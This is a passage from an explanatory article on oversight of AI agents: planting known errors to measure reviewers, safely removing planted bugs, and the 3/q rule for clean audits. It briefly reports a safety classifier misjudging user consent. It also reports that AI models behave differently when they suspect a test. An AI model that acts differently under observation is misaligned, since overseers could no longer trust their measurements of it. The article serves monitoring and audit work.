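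In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Planting such an error requires writing a whole conversation in which the user seems to have given permission. Convincing omissions are also difficult to create. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Reusing real errors that the organisation discovered late would avoid some of this work and would include the kinds that reviewers are known to miss.

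Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use the results to watch and judge employees, and that reviewers could learn to find canaries instead of real errors.

#### Removing them safely

Anthropic's experiment with testers posed no danger, because it changed only the text of the request and approving it did not run the command. This method works for permission requests, but planting a bug in code is riskier, because other agents may start building on the code within minutes of its approval. The company could plant the bug in a separate copy, or block the approved change until software has removed the bug. In either case, the reviewer then has to check the original work, as an officer does with a bag after a projected threat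 image.

### Clean audits and the 3/q rule

Seeded errors measure the reviewer's performance, so an organisation has to audit an agent's real output to find out whether the agent is reliable enough to work without review. If a share q of outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − q)^n, which falls below 5 per cent when n reaches about 3/q. To say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below q, the organisation therefore needs to audit about 3/q randomly chosen outputs and find no errors.

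In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.85 per cent, and showing that the rate is below that takes 352 audits that find no errors. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. In the experiment with financial briefs, the AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which supports an error rate below about 2.1 per cent. The break-even rate was 4.5 per cent, so the review was unnecessary at those costs.

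A good agent can easily fail the test. If its true error rate is half of 0.85 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 352 audits. The result applies only to the kind of work audited, and a new version of the agent may need new audits.

The rule holds only if the auditor finds every error. An auditor who misses 30 per cent of them needs about 500 clean audits instead of 352 to support the same claim. Because a reliable agent makes few errors, the auditor may miss a larger share of them than in a test where errors are common. The organisation can measure the auditor's miss rate by planting known errors in a small share of the audited items, then excluding those errors when it counts the agent's own mistakes.
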